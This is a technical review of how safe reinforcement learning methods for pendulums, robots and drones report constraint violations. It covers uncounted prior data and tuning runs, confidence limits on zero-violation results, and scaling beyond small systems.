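*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested agents on a pendulum, with a reward for holding the pole at 0.8 radians from vertical. Plain SAC had multiple violations, while two versions that combined SAC with a barrier method had none. Both versions use *backup policies*, which can bring the system to a set of safe states, and override the agent's action when necessary. One version also trains a new backup policy during learning, which enlarged the region in which the agent could operate and brought it closer to the states with the highest reward.

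Learning to predict danger better can reduce violations even if it does not eliminate them. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) compares a new *safety critic* with an earlier one on an inverted pendulum. A safety critic is a network that estimates whether taking an action in a given state will lead to danger. Each episode lasts up to 200 steps and ends early if the pole reaches the unsafe region. The new critic had far fewer of these failures in total. The study also compares the learned safe regions with one computed numerically, which helps show whether a critic avoided failures only by treating most states as dangerous.

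In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026), the agent moves through a grid city and observes only its two coordinates and whether it is school time. During school time, pedestrians block the shortest route. Given rules determine whether the next move is safe, but a move that is safe now can still commit the agent to a dangerous street. The agent therefore chooses whole stretches of road, each ending at the next intersection, and a critic estimates the probability of completing each stretch safely.

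Ascari and colleagues plotted cumulative violations over ten runs. On their larger map, the method produced almost no violations when the critic was trained beforehand. When the critic learned alongside the policy, the method produced 87% fewer violations than the same learning algorithm without protection and 83% fewer than a Lagrangian version. This difference between the two settings would be expected if the critic needs experience of danger before it can recognise it. The rules were correct and the sensors free of noise, so even the critic that learned alongside the policy had reliable information about each move.

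The way some systems work makes zero violations easier to achieve. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) simulates the turning motion of a vehicle with four state variables and measures the fraction of time the vehicle was unsafe in each round of training. This fraction was highest for REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm, lower for CPO and zero for the paper's own method. That method intervenes near the limit and chooses a correction from the system's most recent motion, without a full dynamics model.

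Their proof, however, assumes that the controls can push the state in every direction independently. A pendulum doesn't meet this condition, because its motor changes the speed directly but the angle only through the speed. If the controls can act in every direction and are strong enough, the agent can turn the system back at the limit itself, so there are no irrecoverable states to avoid. The guarantee also assumes continuous time, so it applies to a learning agent only as the interval between the agent's decisions shrinks towards zero.

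Luo and Ma did not compare methods that share a dynamics model. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. Its method samples several possible versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if the policy's expected cost stays within a tightened budget in every version. The comparison method used the same kind of model but checked the policy only against the model's average prediction.

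Over five runs, the full method met the constraint at every round of training, while the version that relied on the average prediction broke it on both tasks. This is more direct evidence than the pole tasks provide that an agent with a dynamics model also has to allow for the model's errors. But Vignola and colleagues measured the largest amount by which the cost exceeded its limit. They did not count violating steps, which can occur even when the expected cost stays within its budget.

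## What do the counts leave out?

CRABS finished its four tasks without a violation. An agent that learns about danger only by failing can't do that, and Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020). A method with no violations must have received information about danger from another source. Collecting that information may also have caused violations, but published counts usually start after it has been collected.

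### Before the count begins

CRABS needs a safe starting policy. To get one, Luo and Ma ran SAC, an ordinary learning algorithm that is also one of their baselines, for 100,000 steps. They checked the policy every 10,000 steps and kept the first safe one. They don't report how often the agent failed during this run, and CRABS's count of zero violations doesn't include those failures.

The preliminary run that produced the safe starting policy probably had violations too, since SAC had at least 80 violating episodes on the pendulum in the main comparison even though it started from that policy. The number of violations needed to reach a safe policy may be small, though, because the preliminary run could have stopped at the first safe checkpoint. On a real machine, checking whether each checkpoint was safe would add to the total, since an unsafe policy would be detected when it failed.

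Leaving out the preliminary run's violations affects the size of the counts more than the ranking of the methods. SAC and CPO started from the same safe policy, and half of the prior data for Recovery RL and SQRL came from it. All five methods benefited from the preliminary run, so adding its violations to every total would leave the differences between them unchanged, though CRABS's total would no longer be zero.

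CRABS also received prior data on two tasks, Move and Swing. Luo and Ma trained its first dynamics model for these tasks on 500 safe episodes, generated by adding noise to the starting policy. Each episode can last 1,000 steps, so the data could contain up to 500,000 steps, compared with 40,000 for Recovery RL and SQRL. Luo and Ma don't say whether they discarded any failed episodes to get 500 safe ones.

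Of the 40,000 steps for Recovery RL and SQRL, 20,000 came from the safe policy and 20,000 from a random one. Luo and Ma don't say how many uncounted violations this data contained. For Upright, the simulator's equations give a rough estimate. With the motor off, the pole passes the limit on the 19th step. Random torques average out to zero, so a random policy should drop the pole about once every 20 steps. If each fall ended an episode, as in the main runs, 20,000 random steps would contain about 1,000 violating episodes, while the plot of counted violations for Upright only goes up to 200.

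Leaving out this data makes Recovery RL and SQRL look safer than they were. Even without it, they had many more violations than CRABS, so including the earlier falls would widen the gap.

### Prior violations in other experiments

The original Recovery RL experiments are much better documented. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the size of each prior dataset and the number of recorded steps that contain a violation.

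| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Object extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Object extraction with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Maze from camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Obstacle avoidance on a physical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

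In the navigation and maze tasks, the researchers placed the agent at random and steered it into the nearest obstacle. They did much the same with the physical robot, a surgical research machine with expensive, delicate arms.

On one of the two navigation tasks, Recovery RL then trained without a violation. The table reporting this result is captioned as Navigation 2, but its numbers fit Navigation 1. Either way, the agent had already learned from at least 455 recorded steps with a violation.

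These earlier violations were important to the result. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed the pretraining on prior data from the object extraction task, the method performed much worse. When they kept the pretraining but stopped the method from updating its estimate of danger during the counted phase, performance fell much less. The method still did well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000. At the same share of violations, that would be about 18 steps with a violation instead of 363.

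SQRL is trained first on an easier task, where failures are tolerated, and then fine-tuned on a harder one. The main results in *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) cover only the fine-tuning, during which a simulated four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with SAC. Failure rates for the first phase appear only as curves in an appendix, although that phase was as long as the fine-tuning for the walking robot (500,000 steps) and twice as long for a robot hand that turns a cube (a million steps).

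Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the first phase could take place in simulation, at low speed or with a person present. Failures in simulation do no damage, but low speed may not reduce the damage much. The walking robot practised at 0.3 metres per second before moving to 0.4, and a fall would probably do similar damage at either speed.

Other papers give less detail. Bharadhwaj and colleagues start every method on their walking task from a controller that has already learned to stand, but don't report how many falls it took to learn this. Thomas and colleagues first collect data with a random policy, and don't say whether their totals include the falls from this stage.

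The definition of failure can also leave out violations. In two navigation tasks, Bharadhwaj and colleagues give the agent a health counter that starts at 25 and drops by 1 for each step inside a trap. They count a failure only when the counter reaches zero. An agent can therefore spend 24 steps of every episode in traps and finish training with no failures.

### What each method knows

CRABS receives the safe set as a formula, while the baselines learn about it from costs. With the formula and a dynamics model, CRABS can check a state that the agent has never visited. A baseline can learn whether a state is outside the safe set only by entering it or by generalising from similar states.

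Thomas and colleagues' method has the same advantage over most of its baselines. They defend the assumption by arguing that engineers often know which states are dangerous: a robot should not hit itself, a car should not be on the wrong side of the road, and a patient's blood sugar should not spike. Bharadhwaj and colleagues instead exclude from their comparison any method that can query whether a state is safe, has a default safe policy, or knows where the unsafe states are. This makes the comparison fairer, but developers who have such knowledge can't learn from it how much that knowledge would help.

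The assumption is reasonable for a pendulum, because the limit of 1.5 radians is part of the task's definition and any developer would know it. But then it would be fairer to give every method the limit. A researcher could use it to label invented states as safe or unsafe and train a baseline's safety critic on them without causing any violations, though the critic would still have to learn which permitted states are irrecoverable.

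An experiment by Bharadhwaj and colleagues suggests that such labels help. They gave each method 1,000 recorded steps from a car navigation task, labelled by whether the car was inside a trap. Failure rates fell for every method, especially their own. But these steps were recorded rather than invented, and the researchers don't say how many involved a trap or how they collected them.

Some tasks have no simple formula to share. Thananjeyan and colleagues' physical robot learned from camera images, and it is hard to specify which combinations of pixels show a collision. The researchers trained a separate neural network to detect collisions from the robot's readings and joint positions. That network presumably needed examples of collisions too, but the researchers don't say how many.

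Prior knowledge can also include the dynamics. Yang and colleagues' safe equilibrium exploration, for example, starts with an exact model of the dynamics in one region. Such knowledge may come from a textbook or from experiments that damaged a machine, so its source matters as much as its content.

### Penalties and tuning runs

The methods in Luo and Ma's comparison also differed in their rewards. SAC lost 30 points for each violation, but Luo and Ma ran Recovery RL without this penalty. This follows Recovery RL's design, which leaves safety to the second policy.

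The difference could matter a lot in Tilt, where every reward is zero or negative and a fall ends the episode. By the simulator's equations, an agent that pushes the pole over at full torque loses less than 5 points before the episode ends, while one that safely holds it upright for all 200 steps loses about 34. Without a penalty, the reward-seeking policy may learn to end the episode with a fall rather than balance the pole safely but imperfectly, and only the recovery policy can prevent the fall. This may explain some of Recovery RL's violations in Tilt.

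The training runs used to choose a penalty also cause violations. Luo and Ma tried four values on two tasks, which took at least eight runs. If each run had about as many violations as SAC did at a penalty of 100 (around 167), the search caused more than 1,300 violations. The published comparison includes only those from runs with the chosen value.

Thomas and colleagues calculate a sufficient penalty instead. They assume that rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and that an irrecoverable state always leads to a violation within H steps. After a violation, the agent receives −C at every step forever. An unsafe action can then earn at most $r_{\max}$ for H steps, followed by −C, while a safe action allows the agent to earn at least $r_{\min}$ forever. Comparing the discounted totals shows that the best policy always chooses a safe action if

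$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must be more than about 0.11 per step. The formula removes the need to tune the penalty directly, but someone still has to choose H. A pendulum has no exact value of H, because a pole that has barely passed the point where it can no longer be saved can stay near its balance point for a very long time before it falls.

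Thomas and colleagues tried two values of H for their method. For the baselines, they list two settings for Recovery RL, with three values each, and one setting for each of three other methods, with four values each. Trying every combination would mean 21 baseline configurations per task, or 84 over their four tasks. They don't report violations from any of these trials. A method that needs little tuning could spare a developer many violations, but the published counts don't reflect this.

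Srinivasan and colleagues consider it unsafe to tune SQRL's two safety settings on the final task, so they tune them in the first phase. This is sensible if failures in that phase do little harm, but it adds more failures to the phase that their main results leave out.

Luo and Ma don't say how many versions of CRABS they tried, or whether any had violations. The zero violations they report cover four runs per task with the final settings. A developer with a single real machine would also have to count any violations that occurred while finding those settings.

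### After the first violation

In all the pole tasks, the episode ends at the first violation, and the simulator returns the pole to its starting state. The count therefore leaves out how hard the pole would have hit something and what the repair would have cost. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a robot that knocks over a carton of milk, which somebody has to clean up before the robot can continue learning. If the first violation destroys the machine, there are no later episodes to count.

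This rule limits the number of violating steps per episode, but it also affects how much practice each agent gets. An agent that drops the pendulum at step 20 of every episode starts 50 episodes in 1,000 steps, while one that never drops it starts only five. If both train for 20,000 steps, the first has 1,000 violations. If both train for 100 episodes, it has only 100, but it also gets a tenth as much practice as the second agent. Researchers comparing agents need to make clear whether they held steps or episodes equal.

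### When is it fair to ignore earlier violations?

A factory trying to improve a working controller already has a safe starting policy. Srinivasan and colleagues mention records of car accidents as possible prior data, and those accidents have already happened whether or not a developer uses the records. In such cases, the developer needs to know only how many further violations each method would cause, which the published counts are meant to measure.

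This defence works if the policy or data would exist whichever method the developer chose. If somebody has to steer a new robot into obstacles because a method needs examples, those collisions result from using the method. Thananjeyan and colleagues reply that people can supervise the collection, so that the robot has fewer uncontrolled violations later. Supervision is a good reason to give these collisions less weight, but they should still be counted.

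Reuse can also justify the cost. If collecting prior data causes P violations, and each of n later tasks causes V more, the total is

$$P+nV.$$

Suppose one method needs no prior data but has 500 violations per task, while another has 800 in its prior data and then 50 per task. The first has fewer violations in total if there is only one task (500 against 850), but the second has fewer if there are two (900 against 1,000). This assumes that the prior data remain useful for the new task. Srinivasan and colleagues' proof of safety requires the first phase to have covered all the states and actions that the agent meets in the second, and old accident records are unlikely to cover them all.

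The defence is only partly convincing for Luo and Ma's starting policy. An engineer who knows roughly how a pendulum moves could write a controller that holds it upright without dropping it. But Luo and Ma assume that the agent has no prior knowledge of the dynamics, and they obtained their starting policy by trial and error. A developer who knows as little as the agent, and has no existing controller, would have to do the same. For that developer, CRABS's zero covers only the violations made while improving a safe policy, and the total would also have to include those made while finding one.

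### What a report should include

Two violation counts are comparable only if readers can see how the researchers obtained each one. A report needs to give:

- The unit, such as violating steps or violating episodes, and the exact definition of a violation.
- The point at which counting starts, and how the researchers obtained the starting policy.
- The size and source of any prior data, with the number of violations it took to collect, including those in discarded episodes.
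- What each method knows in advance about the safe set and the dynamics, and any penalty in its reward.
- Whether a violation ends the episode, and whether the methods trained for equal numbers of steps or episodes.
- The number of settings tried for each method, and the violations in those trials.
- The number of final runs, with a separate count for each.

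## How much does a count of zero prove?

CRABS completed four runs on each of its tasks without a violation. A method that can never have a violation would produce that result, but a method that has one in every six runs on average would also complete four runs without one about half the time. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs either many more runs or an argument about how the method works, which would also cover runs not yet carried out.

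### The highest risk that fits the data

Let p be the probability that a run contains at least one violation. If runs are independent, the probability that all n of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the value at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p_{\max})^n=0.05,\qquad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless. For large n the limit is close to 3/n, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

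| Clean runs | Upper limit on p (95% confidence) | 3/n | Value of p that gives a clean record half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% | 21% |
| 4 | 53% | 75% | 16% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 13% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 7% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 3% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% | 0.2% |

If CRABS had a violation in 53% of its runs on Upright, Luo and Ma would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no violations in four runs. The true rate is probably much lower, but four runs are too few to rule out 53%. Ten runs without a violation would lower that upper limit to 26%.

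Pooling the four tasks helps a little, because sixteen clean runs limit the average of the four tasks' probabilities to 17%. A single task's probability could still be higher. Swing's, for example, could be 53% if the other three were zero.

A count of zero in a small sample can be enough to show an improvement when the existing rate is high. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

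Luo and Ma write that the baselines they compared with CRABS always had many violations, so presumably each baseline had some in all four of its runs. If CRABS and a baseline were equally likely to have a clean run, and four of their eight runs were clean, the chance that all four were CRABS runs would be 1 in 70. Four runs are therefore good evidence that CRABS is safer than the baselines, but weak evidence that its own risk is close to zero.

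Stronger evidence would take a lot of GPU time. To show that fewer than 5% of runs on Upright have a violation, Luo and Ma would have needed 59 clean runs. At 12 hours each, those runs would take about a month on one GPU. The same test on Swing, at 60 hours a run, would take almost five months.

### What the limit takes for granted

The formula applies only to further runs of the same kind. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical evidence, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. A simulator can check for a violation at every step, so detection is rarely a problem in these experiments. However, an experiment can be too short, because an agent that goes 100,000 steps without a violation may still commit one later if it keeps learning.

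The formula also assumes that the researchers didn't choose the method's settings by looking at the same runs. Suppose they try five settings, each with a 30% chance of a violation in each run, and keep one that gives four clean runs. Any one setting has a 24% chance of giving four clean runs, but the chance that at least one of the five gives them is about 75%, so the published zero would mostly reflect the selection.

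*RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses language models to evolve new learning algorithms, shows this effect in ordinary scores. Its search kept the best of many candidates, and when the researchers reran the winners, the new scores were slightly lower than the recorded ones on seven of nine tasks. The remedy is to fix the settings first, then count violations only in new runs.

### Why clean episodes are weaker evidence than they look

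The 3/n limit assumes independent trials, and episodes within a training run are not independent. The policy in episode 200 depends on the data from the first 199, and so do the dynamics model and the barrier certificate in CRABS. An error in any of them can affect many later episodes. Four clean runs of 300 episodes each therefore don't justify a limit of 3/1,200, or 0.25%, on the probability of a violation per episode.

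The risk also changes during training. CRABS begins with a cautious policy and moves towards states with more reward, which in Tilt, Move and Swing are closer to the safety limit. A hundred episodes without a violation near the starting state are therefore little evidence that the first episode near the limit will be safe.

Suppose that in 30% of runs the certificate wrongly includes some irrecoverable states, and the agent then has 10 violating episodes out of 300. In the other 70% it has none. On average, 1% of episodes contain a violation, which is four times the supposed limit of 0.25%. Yet four runs would all be clean 24% of the time. The 1,200 clean episodes are evidence against a risk of at least 0.25% in every episode, whatever happened in earlier ones, but they can't rule out a risk concentrated in some of the runs.

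Episodes can be independent once training has stopped. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) froze each trained policy and tested it in 10,000 episodes, each with a new random starting state. A four-legged robot trained with TRPO-Lagrangian had no safety failures, which put an upper limit of 0.04% per episode on its failure rate. This is slightly higher than 3/n because they adjusted the confidence level to account for testing several noise settings.

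That is a much tighter limit than any small set of training runs can provide, but it measures something different. GS and colleagues trained only one policy per algorithm on each task, so the result applies to that policy and not to one from a second training run. It also doesn't cover violations during training. They counted a safety failure only when an episode's total cost exceeded 100, so if each violating step costs 1, an episode with 100 violating steps would not count as a failure.

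Testing a few trained agents instead of one doesn't remove the problem. Singh and colleagues tested the agents from three training runs in about 2,400 episodes, none of which had three or more violations. If the episodes are independent, the upper limit on the rate of such episodes for these agents is about 0.13%. But three training runs are a sample of only three for judging whether a fourth would produce an agent that behaves as well.

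### How much results vary between runs

In the CRAX seed study by Tomilin and colleagues, the confidence interval on the final score, averaged across tasks, narrowed from about 90% of the mean with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten runs, the interval was still about 30% on the hardest tasks and 5% on the easiest. Tomilin and colleagues attribute the wide intervals on hard tasks to occasional runs in which the agent fails to learn a useful policy.

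A researcher who stopped after three runs would have seen no sign of a problem on the two tasks where the first three runs happened to agree.

The study concerns final scores, not rare violations, and the same kind of interval fails completely for a count of zero. Its width depends on how much the runs differ, so if all four runs have zero violations, the interval has zero width. Luo and Ma's plots shade one standard deviation around each average, so the shaded band for CRABS's violations has no width either. A reader could take this for certainty, although four runs without violations are compatible with a risk of 53%.

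Runs in small environments can also go either very well or very badly. On MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, *RLDISCOVER* reports that a run either solves the task with a score of about −130 or fails with exactly −200. In an early test of one algorithm, two of three runs failed, and the average score was −178.6. Over ten runs, the same algorithm solved the task eight times and averaged −144.9. If its true failure rate is 20%, three runs would contain no failures about half the time. Violations that occur in only some runs would be just as easy to miss.

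Comparing agents takes particularly large samples when each run is scored only yes or no. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two kinds of agent to find a ball in a small grid world, with 30 runs of each. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in the final success rate would take about ten pairs of runs. Detecting the same difference in the share of runs that "acquired" the task, judged by whether a run reached a threshold twice in a row, would take about a hundred pairs.

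That number doesn't carry over directly to violations, because Reveron-Fonseca found that 76% of the variation in the verdict came from randomness in the test episodes, whereas a training violation either happened or didn't. But recording only whether a run was clean discards information. Two pendulum runs can both be clean even if one agent never passed the vertical faster than 0.5 radians per second and the other reached 1.5, just below the speed at which the pole becomes irrecoverable. Reporting each run's smallest margin would show that difference without extra training.

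### From a known model to five networks

A proof can cover runs that never took place. Suppose the exact equations of motion are known and include no randomness. If a function meets the three conditions for a barrier certificate under those equations, the system can never leave the certified region. This conclusion does not depend on the number of test runs and has no error rate.

A proof of safety depends on the equations used to model the system. With the standard motor, a proof could show that a policy holds the pendulum still at 0.40 radians, just inside the motor's limit. If the real motor is 10% weaker, the same policy will drop the pole, even though the proof is still correct for the pendulum in the equations.

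CRABS isn't given the system's equations, so it needs a calibrated dynamics model, meaning one whose predicted set of next states always contains the true one. Luo and Ma call it an open question how to obtain a model that is calibrated in theory, especially for states unlike those in its training data. An exploring agent has to enter such states to improve.

CRABS uses its five neural networks in place of a calibrated model, which Luo and Ma describe as a "coarse approximation". Each network predicts a probability distribution for the next state, but CRABS keeps only the average of each distribution. It checks only the lowest certificate value among the five averages, so safety depends on whether the true next state could have a lower value than all of them.

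Even under the favourable assumption that the true next state behaves like a sixth prediction from the same source, it would have the lowest value of the six one time in six. Most of these cases would be harmless, since the system leaves the certified region only if the value falls below zero, and even then it may not be in danger. But the proof requires the predictions to cover the worst case every time. The networks can also share an error, for example if none of them was trained on data from a certain part of the state space, and then their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

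Luo and Ma acknowledge the lack of a formal guarantee. They plot how much the five predictions differ, but they don't report how often the true next state had a lower certificate value than all five. This would be easy to measure in a simulator and would show how close CRABS came to meeting its central assumption.

### Noise and starting states

A count of zero is easier to reach in the pole tasks because the simulated physics has no randomness and every episode starts from the same state. If the policy also takes no random actions and doesn't change, every episode is identical, so one episode without a violation proves that later episodes of the same length will have none. CRABS adds random variation to its actions during training, so its training episodes differ, but they all start at a point where the certificate is positive by construction.

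Luo and Ma give a version of their formula for a range of starting states, but for simplicity they use a single starting state. With a range, the certified region would have to include every starting state from the beginning of training, when the dynamics model is least accurate.

Noise is a bigger problem in Tilt, because the best position is at the edge of what the motor can hold. A small push outwards would make the pole irrecoverable, so an agent in a noisy version would have to stay back from the edge and earn less reward. The effect of noise on other methods is hard to predict. When GS and colleagues added noise to the sensor readings of a simulated car, the share of episodes over the cost limit rose from 3.7% to 20.4% for a policy trained with PPO-Lagrangian, but fell from 19.5% to 13.8% for one trained with PPO, which ignores cost.

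Some kinds of noise make a guarantee of zero violations impossible. Vignola and colleagues assume Gaussian noise in every state variable, so a disturbance of any size is possible and no state is strictly viable. Their theorem instead limits the expected cost of every training episode, with high probability. It requires a policy known from the start to stay below the budget by some margin, so the budget can't be zero.

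The theorem depends on sampling enough possible versions of the dynamics for at least one to be close to the truth. If each sample has a probability q of being close enough, the required number M satisfies

$$(1-q)^M\le\delta,$$

where δ is the accepted chance that none is. This is the same calculation as for clean runs. In their bound, q shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables. If q were 5% for one variable, it would be 0.25% for two and about 0.0006% for four. With δ at 5%, the method would need about 1,200 samples for a pendulum and 480,000 for a cart with a pole.

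Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples than the theorem requires were enough in practice. But the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply with so few samples, so the evidence is again a count of successful runs. They had five on each task, which puts an upper limit of 45% on the probability that another run would break the constraint.

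## Do results on small systems carry over to larger ones?

The proof by Vignola and colleagues requires a number of sampled models that grows quickly with the size of the system. Under the illustrative assumptions that gave 480,000 models for a cart with a pole, a drone with ten state variables would need about 30 trillion.

Two things become harder as the number of state variables grows: searching the state space for safe states, and learning how the system moves.

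### Searching the state space

The most thorough way to find the viable states is to put a grid over the state space and work out the answer at every point. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is the standard method of this kind. Let h(x) be the margin by which state x satisfies the safety limit, negative if x is ruled out. The method computes

$$V(x)=\max_{u}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ h\big(x(t)\big),$$

where x(t) is the path that starts at x under the controls u. V(x) is the smallest margin along the safest possible path. If it is zero or more, the state is viable. Up to the accuracy of the grid, this gives the largest safe region that any method could find.

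The cost is a grid that grows exponentially. The table assumes 100 points per variable and four bytes to store each value.

| State variables | Grid points | Memory for one copy of V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 4 megabytes |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 400 megabytes |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 40 gigabytes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 terabytes |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 400 exabytes |

At this resolution, one machine can handle about five variables in practice. A coarser grid doesn't help much. Ten points per variable would bring a ten-variable system down to 40 gigabytes, but the angles on Upright would then be a third of a radian apart. That is too coarse, because the motor can only hold the pole still within 0.41 radians of vertical. Yun and colleagues computed V for their three-variable unicycle but consider the method impractical for their ten-variable drone.

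The computation grows even faster if the agent must also learn the dynamics. In the method of Yang and colleagues, the slowest step removes predictions that break the Lipschitz condition. Let N be the number of state-action pairs and M the largest number of possible next states for any pair. There are up to NM predictions to check, each against N pairs with up to M next states, so one pass takes up to N²M² operations. A pass may remove only one prediction, so the method may need NM passes, and the total time is at most proportional to N³M³.

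Their pendulum has 3,087 pairs. Adding two variables with 21 values each would multiply this by 441, to 1.36 million. This alone would multiply the bound by 441 cubed, or about 86 million, so a bound of one second for the pendulum would become 2.7 years for the larger system. M also grows, because the initial model for the pendulum allows every next state within three grid steps of the true one, which is 29 grid points in two dimensions but 425 in four. Including this growth raises the bound from 2.7 years to more than 8,500 years.

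These are worst cases, and a real run can stop many comparisons early. The method still finished on Yang and colleagues' unicycle, which has 35,805 pairs, nearly 12 times as many as the pendulum. But a faster computer would let the method handle only one or two more variables.

Yang and colleagues suggest replacing the grid with neural networks. One would estimate how close each state-action pair is to a violation, another would estimate which next states are possible, and a third would search for the most dangerous of these. This would remove the exponential growth, but a network can wrongly label an unsafe pair as safe, so the proof would no longer hold.

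CRABS, the method of Luo and Ma, already works without a grid. It searches for weak points in its certificate with 10,000 candidate states. Spread evenly, these would give 100 values per variable in two dimensions, ten in four dimensions, and between two and three in ten dimensions. The candidates move towards weak points, so the search is better than an even spread, but it is still more likely to miss a weak point in a larger space.

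### Learning an accurate model

Luo and Ma gave a different reason for staying with small systems. In their experience, models of larger systems needed much more data to predict long trajectories and were harder to make accurate and calibrated, even for the kinds of states they had trained on. They suspected that CRABS would need either better models or more tolerance of model errors.

Results on small systems may not carry over to larger ones, partly because a model that predicts more variables has more chances to be wrong. Suppose a model predicts a range for each variable, and each range contains the true value 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that every range is correct for 100 steps is 82% with two variables but only 37% with ten. Reaching 82% with ten variables would require each range to be correct 99.98% of the time. Wider ranges would achieve this, but they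 would also make the agent more cautious.

Some wrong predictions are harmless. Yang and colleagues point out that the agent stays safe if the worst outcome the model predicts is at least as dangerous as the true one. For a drone whose only limit is a ceiling, an error in its predicted sideways position does not affect safety.

The number of unknowns can also be much smaller than the number of state variables. For a robot with a known structure, Yang and colleagues suggest setting a plausible range for each uncertain quantity, such as mass or friction. A drone has ten state variables, but if only its mass is uncertain, the agent has to learn just one number. This is much easier than learning from data how the whole system moves, as CRABS does.

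Researchers have since used learned models for safe exploration in larger systems. Vignola and colleagues replaced their Gaussian process with a set of neural networks and required the policy to meet the cost constraint under all of them. They tested this version on simulated robots from Safety Gym and on tasks from another collection, RWRL. They also report safe learning on a physical robot.

This is progress on the obstacle that Luo and Ma described, but the problem it addresses is easier because the constraint applies only to expected cost and the theory assumes a prior model with a known bound on its error. The prior model can come from a simulator or existing data. The evidence on avoiding all violations without a prior model still comes from systems with two to four variables.

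### A backup policy instead of a grid

Yun and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are known, which avoids model error, and check only the system's current state, which removes the need for a grid. Their method, PS2-RL (Provably Safe, yet Scalable RL), starts from a small region around a steady condition, such as a drone hovering at a height of two metres. A short calculation proves that a standard linear controller can keep the system in this region, called the *base set*, forever.

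A *backup policy* then extends the safe region. Its task is to bring the system into the base set within a fixed time T without a violation. The states from which it succeeds form the set

$$\mathcal{C}_T=\big\{x:\ \Phi(x,T)\in\mathcal{B}\ \text{ and }\ \Phi(x,t)\in\mathcal{S}\ \text{ for all } 0\le t\le T\big\},$$

where Φ(x, t) is the state that the backup policy reaches from x after time t, $\mathcal{B}$ is the base set and $\mathcal{S}$ is the safe set. Nobody has to compute this set in full. To test whether the current state belongs to it, the method simulates the backup policy for one second for the unicycle or two seconds for the drone.

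A separate policy learns the task. Before each of its actions takes effect, the method solves a small optimisation problem to find the nearest action that still allows a safe return. If the proposed action already does, it stays unchanged. The correction is part of the policy during training, so the agent learns which actions earn the most reward after correction.

The backup policy is a neural network, and the safety proof holds even if it performs poorly. The simulation includes the policy's mistakes, so the permitted set excludes any state from which the policy would fail. A poor backup policy makes this set smaller and lowers the reward.

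An experiment on the drone confirmed that the correction keeps it safe. When Yun and colleagues removed the correction from a trained policy, the drone crossed its ceiling in all 1,000 test episodes. When they added it to a policy trained without it, all 1,000 episodes were safe. Training with the correction still improved performance, reducing the position error by about 45%.

The method scales better than a grid because it follows a single simulated path. It also has to calculate how a small change in the current state would alter that path, which takes time proportional to Nn³ for n state variables and N simulated steps. Nn³ grows about 185-fold from the unicycle (20 steps, three variables) to the drone (100 steps, ten variables). The measured time per decision rose much less, from 0.34 to 0.62 milliseconds, and the time to train the task policy rose from 4.35 to 12.75 hours. Going from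 ten variables to 100 would multiply n³ by 1,000, while a grid would grow from 10²⁰ points to 10²⁰⁰.

### Results with three and ten variables

Both tasks reward the agent for following a path that leaves the safe set. The drone's path is a vertical loop with a radius of 1.5 metres. The top of the loop is half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling, and the drone has to flip over while flying it.

Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times per task and tested each trained policy in 1,000 episodes. The baselines include *CBF-RL*, which corrects actions with a barrier function designed in advance, and *model predictive shielding* (MPS), which switches to a recovery policy when the proposed action would leave no safe way back. The errors in the table are averages over the middle half of the runs.

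| Method | Unicycle: safe episodes | Unicycle: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| SAC, penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| CBF-RL | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| MPS | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
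| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

Several methods had a perfect safety record, so the main advantage of PS2-RL is that it also followed the path closely. Learning the backup policy instead of designing it by hand roughly halved the error.

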